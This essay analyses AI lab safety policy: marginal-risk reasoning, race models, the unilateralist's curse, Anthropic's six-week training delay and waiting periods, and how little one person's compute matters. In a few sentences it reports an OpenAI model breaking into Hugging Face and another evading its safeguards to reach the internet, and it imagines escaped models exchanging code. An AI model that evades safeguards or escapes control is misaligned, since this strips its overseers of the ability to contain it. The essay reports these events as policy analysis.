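A company that wants to relax its safeguards must first establish that a rival's model is as dangerous as its own. Companies find it hard to judge the danger of even their own models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 with stricter safeguards before it had determined whether the model needed them. OpenAI's chief scientist said the company was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Companies know much less about a rival's model, and the rival's publicity may exaggerate its abilities.

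The company must then show that the rival's safeguards are weaker. Williams and colleagues point out that developers keep some safeguards secret and that different techniques can give equal protection. A model's behavior may not reveal all the precautions behind it.

A company that overestimates its rival's safeguards spends money keeping its own in place unnecessarily. If it underestimates them, it may relax its own and make the world more dangerous. Commercial pressure favours underestimating, because strong safeguards are expensive. OpenAI, for example, estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the model use it monitors.

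### Would misusers gain nothing?

Suppose the company has assessed its rival correctly. A terrorist who wants help with a weapon could already get it from the rival's model, so it may seem that weakening the safeguards on an equally capable second model would make no difference. Williams and colleagues set out three conditions that must hold for misuse to stay the same:

- misusers know about the riskier model
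- they can easily switch to it
- they gain nothing from using both models together

They consider the first two questionable and the third unlikely to hold.

Suppose 100 people want to misuse a model in this way. If 90% of them know about the rival's model, and 90% of those can get it to work, 81 people already have the help they want. If the second company's product is famous and easy to use, removing its safeguards could give that help to up to 19 more people. The number with access could therefore rise by almost a quarter, even though the first two conditions hold for most of the misusers.

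Combining models can matter more. For example, an attack might have two difficult steps. Suppose the rival's model completes the first step 80% of the time and the second 10% of the time, while the company's model has the reverse success rates. Each model alone completes the attack 8% of the time, so a test of the whole attack would rate them as equally dangerous. But someone who uses each model for the step it does better would succeed 64% of the time.

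The conditions are easiest to satisfy when an equally capable model is free to download, widely known and simple to run without its safeguards. If nearly everyone who would misuse the second model is already using the first, and the two have the same strengths, stricter safeguards on the second will prevent little misuse. Williams and colleagues say the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI seems to permit comparison with such open models for security risks but is less clear about safety risks.

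### Accidents grow with the number of users

The argument is much weaker for accidents. If a chatbot gives someone dangerous medical advice or encourages a delusion, it doesn't help that a different chatbot would have been just as bad, because the person was not looking for a harmful model and would not have switched to one.

Suppose a careless company has 10 million users and a careful one has 100 million. Weak safeguards lead to ten serious accidents a year per million users, and strong safeguards lead to one. Each company then causes 100 accidents a year. If the careful company copies its rival's safeguards, its own accidents rise to 1,000 and the total rises from 200 to 1,100.

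The careful company might reply that its customers will leave if its safeguards make the product slower or more restrictive. Suppose it keeps the safeguards and half its users move to the rival. It then causes 50 accidents and the rival causes 600, for a total of 650. Even if 90% of its users left, the total would be 1,010, still lower than if it had relaxed its safeguards. As long as the accident rates and the total number of users stay the same, each user it keeps is better protected than they would be with the rival.

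Williams and colleagues expect marginal-risk reasoning to be even less reliable for models that act against their developers' wishes. Several such models might escape control and make one another more dangerous, for example by exchanging code. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during testing, before anyone outside OpenAI could use the model, so no customer could have gotten the same thing from a competitor.

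### How much risk does one more developer add?

For disasters that a model causes on its own, the risk that one more developer adds is the probability that its model causes a disaster and no other developer's model does. This added risk can range from almost none to almost all of the developer's own risk.

Suppose ten developers each have an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one is

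$$1 - 0.99^{10} \approx 9.56\%.$$

An eleventh developer raises the chance of a catastrophe to 10.47%. The other ten will probably not cause one, so the newcomer adds 0.90 percentage points, nearly its full 1%. The others' carelessness therefore doesn't excuse the risk it adds.

The result changes when disaster is already likely. Suppose each developer has an 80% chance of building a superintelligent system, and whichever system comes first decides humanity's fate. That system has a 90% chance of being disastrous. With two developers, the total risk is

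$$0.9 \times (1 - 0.2^2) = 86.4\%.$$

With three developers, it is $0.9 \times (1-0.2^3) = 89.28\%$. The first developer adds 72 percentage points and the third adds only 2.88, although an equal share of the total would be almost 30.

In the remaining case, all the developers use the same method, which has a 1% chance of containing a hidden flaw. Every model built with the method causes a catastrophe if the flaw exists, and none does otherwise. The total risk is 1% whether one developer uses the method or ten do, so another developer using it adds nothing. Real developers do use similar technology, so their risks are probably somewhere between fully shared and independent. If half of each developer's 1% risk came from a shared flaw and half was independent, an eleventh developer would add about 0.47 percentage points to the total risk.

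| Case | Total risk | Added by any one developer | Sum of what each adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven developers, independent 1% risks | 10.47% | 0.90 points | 9.95 points |
| Three developers, first system decides | 89.28% | 2.88 points | 8.64 points |
| Eleven developers, one shared flaw | 1% | 0 points | 0 points |

In the middle row, each developer can truthfully say that withdrawing alone would reduce the risk by less than three points, but if all three withdrew, it would fall by more than 89 points. Added together, the three individual reductions account for less than a tenth of the danger. A low marginal risk may therefore mean only that the outcome is overdetermined, in which case an agreement among the developers could reduce the risk far more than any one of them can alone.

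Critics of marginal risk have argued more simply that there are only three to ten frontier developers, so each one's marginal risk should be at least a tenth of the total. If the total is an unacceptable chance of human extinction, a tenth of it is probably unacceptable too. This argument repeats the mistake of inferring an effect from a share. Overdetermination and shared flaws can make one developer's marginal risk far smaller than a tenth of the total, as the second and third rows show. But another competitor might also raise its marginal risk by making the others hurry and take more risks.

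### When the baseline moves

Small increases can add up if each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose a rule lets a company release a model that raises the overall risk by up to 1% of its current level. If ten companies each use the full allowance once a month, the risk after a year is

$$1.01^{120} \approx 3.3$$

times what it was at the start, although no company has broken the rule. A company that wants to raise the risk by 20% at once would break it, but could get there through nineteen smaller releases. The smaller releases would not be safer in total, but each would look acceptable beside the one before.

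Williams and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" problem. They also describe a faster version, in which one company abandons its safeguards and the others follow, so the least responsible developer sets the standard for everyone. In both versions, each company may be able to defend its own decision while nobody is responsible for the total risk.

Fixing the baseline at a particular date prevents this kind of drift. One of Anthropic's thresholds for biological and chemical weapons is whether a model could replace a scarce expert whom a team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic suggests assuming that, without the model, the team would have only the best AI models of 2023, so a rival's release in 2026 can't raise the threshold. Microsoft instead considers what its models add to currently available tools, including open models, so its baseline can move with every new release.

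OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival should also limit the drift. If two companies kept this promise and knew exactly how strong each other's safeguards were, the one with weaker safeguards could never point to the other to justify weakening them further. But suppose both start with safeguards of strength 100, and each underestimates the other's by 10%. The first company thinks its rival is at 90 and drops to just above that. The rival then thinks the first company is at about 81 and drops to just above that. After ten adjustments, their safeguards are at about 35, and each company still believes it has been more careful than the other throughout.

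A limit on the industry's total risk would stop the accumulation more directly. But someone would have to measure that total and decide which companies may use the remaining allowance, and no company can do that for its competitors.

### Excuses and defences

Some people reject competitor clauses on moral grounds, since "everyone else is doing it" rarely excuses endangering other people's lives. If a laboratory is so careless with viruses that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, the existence of an equally careless laboratory doesn't make its conduct acceptable. A correct calculation of marginal risk supports the same conclusion. If the two laboratories' risks are independent, closing the first still lowers the monthly risk by 0.99 percentage points. The moral objection and the calculation lead to different conclusions only when others would very likely cause the harm anyway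 or when the risks share causes.

Courts may not accept the excuse either. Williams and colleagues warn that a company that adopts a safeguard and later removes it will struggle to argue that it couldn't have foreseen the harm. They also compare this to asbestos cases, in which some courts have rejected the same excuse.

The companies' best defence is that they make the world safer by continuing to compete, which is a different claim from adding little risk. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stopped while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and help the public. Defenders of such companies say that people choose to work there because they hope to improve the outcome, not because the marginal risk is small. Critics answer that they object to the rule itself,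 which a company can use whether or not it improves anything.

The example with three developers shows how much depends on this claim. The third developer added 2.88 points when each system had a 10% chance of being safe. If its research raised that chance to 13% for every developer's system, the total risk would be $0.992 \times 0.87$, or 86.3%, slightly less than the 86.4% without it. But if its presence made everyone hurry and the chance fell to 7%, the total risk would be 92.3%, and the third developer would have added 5.9 points. With a change of three percentage points in one direction, the third developer slightly reduces the total risk, and with the same change in the other, it adds about twice as much risk as before. Nobody can currently measure such an effect that precisely.

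Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as a comparison with the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Some of those risks are unavoidable for any single company, such as those from models that people have already downloaded. Others depend on what competitors do next, which Anthropic's own choices may influence. A company that lowers its safeguards because its rivals' are weak gives those rivals the same reason to keep theirs weak.

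## What one laboratory changes by slowing down

A laboratory that worries about its next model can delay training it or not train it at all. The usual objection is that its rivals would carry on, so an equally dangerous model would arrive at about the same time from a company that may take less care. This is the excuse from replaceability, applied to a whole company. If the objection is right, a laboratory that stops loses its income and influence without gaining the world any time.

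The excuse depends on how far behind the rivals are and whether they would behave the same way if the laboratory slowed down.

### The promise that Anthropic dropped

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped its promise to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. It explained that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. More powerful models were available before longer studies ended.

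The company also said that the US government had turned towards competitiveness and economic growth, and that a single company might be unable to build some of the strictest safeguards. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND that describes protection against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

That last reason is incomplete. A company that can't build the safeguards can still pause as it promised. Being unable to build them justifies dropping the promise only if a pause by one company would do too little good to outweigh its drawbacks. Anthropic did not argue this in its announcement, but it did in the policy itself, where it warned that the least careful developers would set the pace if a careful one stopped.

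Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, rejects any such condition. He argues that a company on track to destroy the world should take every chance to delay that outcome, whatever its competitors do. This is easy to accept for someone who is certain of disaster, since no rival could make the outcome worse, but harder for someone who thinks the outcome depends on which company builds powerful AI first.

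### A race in which safety costs speed

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman analysed this kind of competition in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability $c$ between 0 and $\mu$, then chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest $c - s$ wins, and $s$ is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster.

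For example, a team with a capability of 1.5 that chooses a safety level of 0.6 scores 0.9. It loses to a team with a capability of 1.2 that chooses a safety level of 0.2 and scores 1.0. The less capable team wins because it takes less care, which raises the chance of disaster from 40% to 80%.

A team values winning safely at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team winning safely at $1-e$, where $e$ is the *enmity* between teams. When $e$ is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when $e$ is 1, it considers another team's safe win as bad as a disaster.

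Suppose there are $n$ teams, none of them knows anybody's capability, including its own, and all of them choose the same $s$. One team considers adding a tiny amount of safety, $d$. It wins in $1/n$ of cases, so it gains $d/n$ from the safer result. But it now loses in an extra $d/\mu$ of cases, and each of those losses costs it $es$. It has no reason to change when the gain and the cost are equal:

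$$\frac{1}{n} = \frac{es}{\mu}, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad s = \frac{\mu}{ne},$$

or 1 if that is smaller. More teams or more enmity means less safety. A wide spread of capabilities means more, because a small cut in precautions is then less likely to change who wins.

The table gives the chance of disaster when $\mu = 2$ and $e = 1$. When teams know everyone's capability, several outcomes can be stable. The last column uses the safest of these.

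| Teams | Know no one's capability | Know only their own | Know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 10 | 80% | 82% | 82% |

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman were surprised that information made the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is behind cuts its precautions to stay competitive, and two teams that know they are equally capable will both drop theirs entirely. Enmity, $e$, matters more than information here. If $e$ falls from 1 to 0.5, the risk with five uninformed teams drops from 60% to 20%.

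If one of five teams withdraws when nobody knows anyone's capability, the risk falls from 60% to 50%, because the remaining teams can be more careful. When everybody's capability is known, the effect depends on which team withdraws. Suppose laboratories A, B and C have capabilities of 2.0, 1.5 and 1.4, and enmity is 1. B would give up all its precautions to win, so A can keep only as much safety as its lead of 0.5 over B allows.

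| Who withdraws | Leader's margin | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.5 | 50% |
| A | 0.1 | 90% |
| B | 0.6 | 40% |
| C | 0.5 | 50% |

This supports the claim that if the leader stops, less careful developers will take the lead. B is no more reckless by nature than A, but it has C close behind. B can't use the same calculation as an excuse to continue, though, because its withdrawal would make everyone safer, while C's would make no difference.

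The model leaves out most of the ways restraint might spread. Each team chooses once, at the same time as the others, so none can slow down and wait to see who follows. No government intervenes, and precautions always slow a team down. A laboratory can't use the model to predict how its rivals would react to a pause, because teams in the model can't react to each other.

### Ten laboratories and one mistake

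Careful laboratories can still produce a bad outcome when each of them decides alone. Suppose ten laboratories have each built the same kind of dangerous model. All of them want to release it only if it is safe, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging that it is. The chance that at least one releases it is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%.$$

Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the *unilateralist's curse* in a 2016 paper. When any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member makes the decision, even if everybody has good intentions and fairly good judgement. This is a best-shot situation, in which the highest contribution determines the result, but here the result is harmful.

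The curse gives a reckless laboratory much more influence over the outcome than a cautious one. With nine ordinary laboratories, the chance of a release is 37%. Adding a tenth that would never release the model leaves the chance at 37%, while adding one that releases everything raises it to 100%. If an ordinary tenth laboratory becomes perfectly cautious, the risk falls by only three percentage points, because its caution matters only when it would have been the only laboratory to release the model.

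The 40% figure depends on the laboratories making mistakes independently. If all ten rely on the same flawed test, the chance of a release may be close to 5%.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people in this position give weight to the group's judgement instead of acting on their own. If a release needed the approval of at least six of the ten laboratories, the chance of a mistaken release would fall from 40% to about 1 in 360,000, again assuming independent errors. But a majority might also hold back a safe model. The rule also has to bind the laboratory that would rather ignore it, and a company can't ensure that just by being cautious itself.

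### A six-week delay and its estimated effect

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had put off pretraining its next model until at least January. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the decision. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the chief executive, Dario Amodei, calling the delay of at least six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

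The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model of AI progress to estimate how long one laboratory's slowdown would delay dangerous capabilities. The median delay was two to three days, according to *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low.

The group also modelled a waiting period before a company may use a new model to help develop the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, and Amodei suggests that the law should require perhaps 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026) ran similar calculations with the same group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, using the arrival of superintelligence as their milestone.

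| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One six-week delay in pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | AI can do all AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
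| 60-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60–90-day wait for each new model | AI can do all AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60–90-day wait for each new model | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5–5 months | Lifland |

The 42-day pretraining delay achieves less than the 14-day wait for two reasons. The delay happens once, while the company repeats the wait with every new model. Anthropic's researchers can also keep testing ideas on existing models during the delay, so when the training run starts, it uses better methods than it would have used in November. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) calls this accumulated progress an "algorithmic overhang". It lets the company recover most of the lost time.

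A waiting period slows the research itself, because it keeps the best assistant out of researchers' hands. But they still have the previous one, which Gould and Bostock give as the reason for the modest delays. Suppose a new model would make research $r$ times as fast as the old one does. During a wait of $w$ days, the researchers do $w$ days of work at the old speed, which the new model would have let them finish in $w/r$ days. The wait therefore costs them

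$$w\left(1 - \frac{1}{r}\right) \text{ days.}$$

If each new model doubles the speed of research, a 14-day wait delays research by seven days, and six waits, one for each generation, delay it by 42. If each model adds only 10% to the speed, the six waits delay it by about eight days. Häggström estimates 84 days for six generations because he generously assumes that all progress stops during every wait.

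This also helps explain why later milestones slip further. More generations of models come before them, so the company has to wait more often. If AI speeds up research so much that new models appear every few weeks, a 60-day wait could leave researchers working with a model several versions behind the latest.

All these estimates fall well short of what Amodei hopes for. Gould and Bostock quote his earlier essay, in which he wrote that an extra year or two before critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. They estimate about a third of a year for a 60-day wait. Lifland doubts that even two years would be enough. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, which probably requires an agreement with China.

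A delay at one company doesn't always delay the first dangerous model by the same amount. If the leader loses four months and the next company is two months behind, that model arrives at most two months later. If the company that slows down was not going to be first, its delay may not change the date at all. On these assumptions, a delay of two or three days at the leading company would probably delay the first dangerous model by as long, because the company's lead is usually longer than that.

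Counting days of delay also leaves out the main purpose of the six weeks, which was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its parameters. A thief would need those parameters to copy the model. If better security prevents a theft, the benefit could be much larger than that of a three-day delay. But outsiders can't easily check how Anthropic uses the time. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had merely finished one round of pretraining and was moving on to post-training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that faking such a public statement would be risky because an employee would probably expose it.

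### What the forecasts leave out

The estimates in the table cover how a delay affects research, but not the chance that the delay changes what other companies or governments do. Even a small chance of that could matter more. If a company's six-week delay has a 1% chance of leading to a law that slows the whole industry by a year, that adds 3.65 days to the expected delay, which is already more than the direct effect. A 10% chance adds more than five weeks.

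The actual chance is much harder to find out. Hours after Amodei's announcement, OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, along with shared safety standards. Both companies may have been responding to the same dangers, although the timing suggests imitation. OpenAI had already delayed training its own most powerful models in September, after one of them got round its safeguards and gained access to the internet.

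Amodei presents the 14-day wait partly as a demonstration of the law he wants. Lifland, who wants much longer waits, agrees that it is useful practice. A company that has already tried the rule can tell legislators how much it costs and where the loopholes are, and its rivals will find it harder to call the rule unworkable. A voluntary measure could also make a law less likely, if legislators conclude that the industry is handling the problem itself.

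China is the rival people mention most often. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue that if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would too. Chinese companies would have less capable American models to *distil*, which means training their own models on the outputs of a stronger one, and the algorithms they could steal would be less advanced. To the extent that this is right, "China will do it anyway" overstates the competition, because part of China's speed comes from the American companies that use China as an excuse not to slow down.

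Lifland would go further and pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States is serious about negotiating. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development only as fast as needed to avoid losing. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Neither has measured how the Chinese government would respond, and its response could make a pause much more valuable or much more dangerous than the forecasts suggest.

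### Can a careful company pull its rivals upwards?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that a company can do more good by developing AI carefully than by staying out. He calls this the "Race to the Top". The company publishes its safety techniques for others to use and its risk analyses to help the public oversee the industry. Its good practices also attract skilled employees, and competitors adopt them to avoid losing those people. He stresses that he doesn't mean hurrying to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

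When an eleventh developer joins ten others, each with an independent 1% risk of causing a catastrophe, the total risk falls only if the newcomer persuades each of the others to cut its own risk by more than about a tenth, from 1% to below 0.9%. That may be possible, but the newcomer's influence would also have to make up for any extra speed it causes.

Amodei's main evidence comes from recruitment. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice, "almost without fail". This is plausible, though he has an interest in the conclusion and gives no figures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but points out that candidates may praise a practice mainly to show that they would fit in at Anthropic.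 That would give the other companies a false impression of the practice's importance.

Anthropic's safety policy offers evidence outsiders can check of one laboratory's influence on others. Within months of its publication in 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks, and some companies later added filters like Anthropic's to guard against biological weapons. Anthropic says these voluntary policies helped inform later laws. But Anthropic was not the only influence, as the British government had also asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023.

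Rivals copied the practice of writing a framework, which requires little sacrifice. They did not adopt a standard practice of pausing even if others continue, and Anthropic eventually dropped its own promise to do so. The company also admits that its danger thresholds did not produce the agreement about risks it had hoped for, and that governments were slow to act. The evidence so far suggests that the race to the top works for safeguards that companies can adopt while staying competitive, and is much weaker for those that would make them fall behind.

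Amodei acknowledges that a leading company can do more to raise other companies' safety standards, but that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz answers that Anthropic's lead makes other companies race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and he considers even the best current safety practices badly inadequate. Since Amodei concedes that the approach works to some extent even for a company that isn't in the lead, Anthropic could give up some of its lead and keep part of its influence.

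### Stopping for good, or stopping to see who follows

In late 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander started a wide argument about whether a company should stop alone, with an essay criticising a position he named SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Alexander would prefer a global pause but thinks it probably won't happen. In that case, he wants the companies that take the danger seriously to have a lead they can use to make their systems safe, and they would lose that lead by stopping.

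Decker (2026) gives an economic version of this argument in *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by the AI company Mechanize. Monitoring and delays cost money, and companies can afford them only if they have a lead and some market power. If the leaders pause, the trailing companies catch up and everybody takes more risks. The race model gives the same result when A withdraws, but it also shows why only a company with a real lead can use this defence.

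Alexander compares a careful AI company that stops alone to a country that gives up its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs, or to good people who desert the Ukrainian army. In *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Pace (2026) objects that these comparisons treat the careful company as a defender. He imagines drug cartels that plan to overthrow the Mexican government, and a group of citizens that arms itself to overthrow the government first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Few governments would welcome the citizens' plan. The analogies differ over whether the careful company's own project is itself dangerous. Alexander's soldiers protect people by fighting, but a laboratory that builds superintelligence adds a risk of its own, even if that risk is smaller than its rival's.

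In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues that any side can adopt the rule "we are the good guys, so we must get there first." He worries that if every company believes it is the most careful, they will all speed up, and each will cite the others as its reason.

*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) proposes an alternative to racing and stopping for good, which much of this dispute treats as a company's only options. The company would stop its frontier training runs on its own terms, move its staff to alignment work and products instead of dismissing them, and invite other companies and countries to join and strengthen the pause. If nobody joined, it would resume training.

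Some illustrative numbers show how much this changes the choice. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, defending Anthropic's refusal to stop alone, supposes that things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds the most powerful AI and a 60% chance if a rival does. Suppose that Anthropic has an even chance of getting there first if it continues, and that a joint slowdown would raise the chance of a good outcome to 90%. Continuing then gives

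$$0.5 \times 80\% + 0.5 \times 60\% = 70\%.$$

If Anthropic stops for good, the chance is 60% when nobody follows and 90% when others do. Stopping is better only if the probability that others follow is above one in three.

Now suppose the laboratory pauses, then resumes if nobody follows, and the lost time lowers its chance of getting there first from 50% to 45%. If nobody follows, the chance of a good outcome is 69%, one point lower than if it had never paused, and if others do follow, it is still 90%. The temporary pause is worth trying if the chance that others follow is above about 5%.

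These figures favour a conditional pause because a failed attempt does little harm and a success does a lot of good. They would be less favourable if even a short pause let a much less careful company take the lead, or if investors and staff left and didn't come back. Irving also points out that a company that promises to resume "if the others don't follow" has to decide what counts as following. A rival might slow one kind of training and speed up another, or announce a pause that nobody can verify. Irving notes that companies don't usually act on such ambiguous evidence, so persuading one to make a conditional promise may be harder than persuading it simply to pause.

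## One person's or one machine's share of computing power

A frontier laboratory controls a whole cluster of chips, but most people who worry about speeding up AI control only a processor or two, or pay an AI company $20 a month. For them, the argument that their contribution barely matters usually holds, because computing power adds up smoothly and each extra unit achieves less than the one before.

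### A millionth of a training run

A model's *loss* measures how badly it predicts text, and is the logarithm of its perplexity. Loss falls as developers use more computing power, following a curve called a *scaling law*:

$$L(C) = L_\infty + A\,C^{-\alpha}.$$

Here $C$ is the number of arithmetic operations in the training run, and $A$ and $\alpha$ are constants that researchers fit to their results. The floor, $L_\infty$, is the loss that would remain with unlimited computing power, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The rest, $L - L_\infty$, is the *reducible loss*. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the law in this form and treats it as a summary of experiments over a limited range, not a universal theorem.

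The exponent $\alpha$ is small. If it is 0.05, doubling computing power lowers the reducible loss by only 3.4%, and halving the reducible loss takes about a million times as much computing power.

Suppose I own a processor that can do $10^{14}$ operations a second, roughly the speed of a good gaming graphics card. I lend it to a laboratory for a month, and the training software keeps it busy 40% of the time. A month has about 2.6 million seconds, so my processor supplies

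$$10^{14} \times 0.4 \times 2.6\times10^{6} \approx 10^{20} \text{ operations.}$$

In a run of $10^{26}$ operations, that is a share of one in a million. For small changes, the scaling law gives

$$\text{fractional fall in reducible loss} \approx \alpha \times \frac{\Delta C}{C} = 0.05 \times 10^{-6},$$

or 5 parts in 100 million. My share is tiny, and it still overstates this effect twentyfold.

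Estimates of the exponent vary, partly because some researchers leave out the floor. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) gives about 0.054 without a floor. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) finds 0.044 without a floor, 0.065 with one, and about 0.032 for the larger runs alone. It also lists an exponent of 0.154, with a floor, for results from 2022. According to *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), omitting the floor can make the exponent look less than half as large as it is. For exponents from 0.032 to 0.154, my processor lowers the reducible loss by 3 to 15 parts in 100 million.

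Loss is an imperfect guide to what a model can do, so I also use a measure of ability to check the answer. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single score. GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. Among models built with the same methods, the score rises by about 0.168 for each increase of one in the natural logarithm of computing power. My processor would therefore raise the score by 0.00000017, about a six-millionth of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

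Even if an important ability appears suddenly at some unknown amount of computing power, a laboratory that is short one processor can still reach that amount by training for longer. In a 100-day run, losing my chip would delay the ability by about nine seconds, the time everyone else's chips would need to make up for it.

Nine seconds could still matter if the stakes are high enough. If a model is worth $1 billion a year to the public, having it nine seconds earlier is worth about $270. If it instead does $1 billion of harm a year, delaying it by nine seconds is worth the same amount. However, the laboratory would probably rent another processor. With a 95% chance of an equally good replacement, the expected effect of withholding my processor falls to about $14. Someone who thinks a model could do far more harm would get a larger figure.

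### A $20 subscription

A customer who pays $20 a month spends $240 a year. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to *The Wall Street Journal*, so the customer's share is

$$\frac{240}{50{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 4.8\times10^{-9},$$

or about one part in 200 million. If the company cut the computing power for its next model by the same fraction, the reducible loss would rise by less than one part in a billion.

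This calculation spreads the money over everything the company does. Suppose instead that all $240 of the subscription went into a single training run. *Orion-100B*, Macrocosmos' account of training a model over the internet, gives a price of about $50 an hour for eight B200 chips, so the money would buy 4.8 hours. At roughly $2\times10^{15}$ operations a second per chip and 40% use, that comes to about $10^{20}$ operations, the same as my processor's month of work. The actual amount would be lower, because the company selling the subscription spends part of the money on answering the customer's questions.

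A customer who cancels can therefore reasonably assume that cancelling will have almost no effect on how fast AI develops. A boycott is different because many people cancel together. If a million subscribers left, the company would lose $240 million a year, about half a percent of its revenue, and investors might react to the trend as well as to the lost revenue.

### A single failed chip

The scaling law treats operations as interchangeable, but a training run also has to coordinate the chips that perform them. In an ordinary data centre, all the chips finish a step before any of them starts the next. One slow or broken chip can therefore hold up all the others, as under a weakest-link rule.

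Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, give the example of Llama 3 405B, which Meta trained on 16,384 chips. Unexpected faults, mostly in the chips or their memory, interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. A single chip was 0.006% of the cluster, but its failure could stop the whole run.

Laboratories deal with this by saving the model's state frequently and keeping spare machines ready. When a failure occurs, they lose the time since the last save plus the time to restart. One missing chip then matters little again, but the spare machines cost money.

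### Pooled training over the internet

Some groups train models on processors that belong to many different people. A contributor can have a much larger share of the computing power in these runs than in a frontier run, because these runs are smaller.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 72 billion parameters. At least 70 contributors took part in the training, and at most 20 updated the model in any one round. Avraham and colleagues trained the smaller Pluralis-8B over 40 days, mostly on consumer graphics cards. The table's estimates of computing power for both runs use a common rule of thumb that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token.

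| | Covenant-72B | Pluralis-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 72 billion | 8.6 billion |
| Training tokens | 1.1 trillion | 500 billion |
| Contributors | at least 70 | 330 |
| Total operations (about) | $4.8\times10^{23}$ | $2.6\times10^{22}$ |
| Compared with a run of $10^{26}$ | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| Average per contributor, at most | $7\times10^{21}$ | $8\times10^{19}$ |

The average contributor to Pluralis-8B supplied slightly less computation than my processor would in a month. My $10^{20}$ operations would be about 0.4% of that run, almost 4,000 times the share those operations would be of a frontier run. With an exponent of 0.05, they would still lower the reducible loss by only about 0.02%.

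Other runs have had more parameters or more machines. Pluralis, the company behind Pluralis-8B, also trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model on more than 1,700 consumer cards. Orion-100B has 100 billion parameters, and TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos’ Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training* calls it the largest decentralized run yet announced. But it used only 48 A100 chips, in five American data centres. At 40% use, those chips would need about two and a half years to perform as many operations as training Covenant-72B took, so the number of parameters is a poor measure of how much computing power people pooled.

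Not all contributors are ordinary people with a spare computer. Each Covenant contributor needed at least eight B200 chips, which cost about $1,200 a day at Macrocosmos's price. Clark (2026) judges in *ImportAI 449* that the resulting model would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but is rather dated for 2026.

The main technical difficulty is communication. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* estimates that the simplest method would take 5,000 years to train a model with 671 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections. Covenant's contributors avoided most of the delay by training separately for 20 minutes at a time, then compressing their updates more than 146-fold before sharing them. An enormous number of home computers could in theory perform as many operations as a frontier training run, but that total ignores the time they would spend waiting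 for each other's updates.

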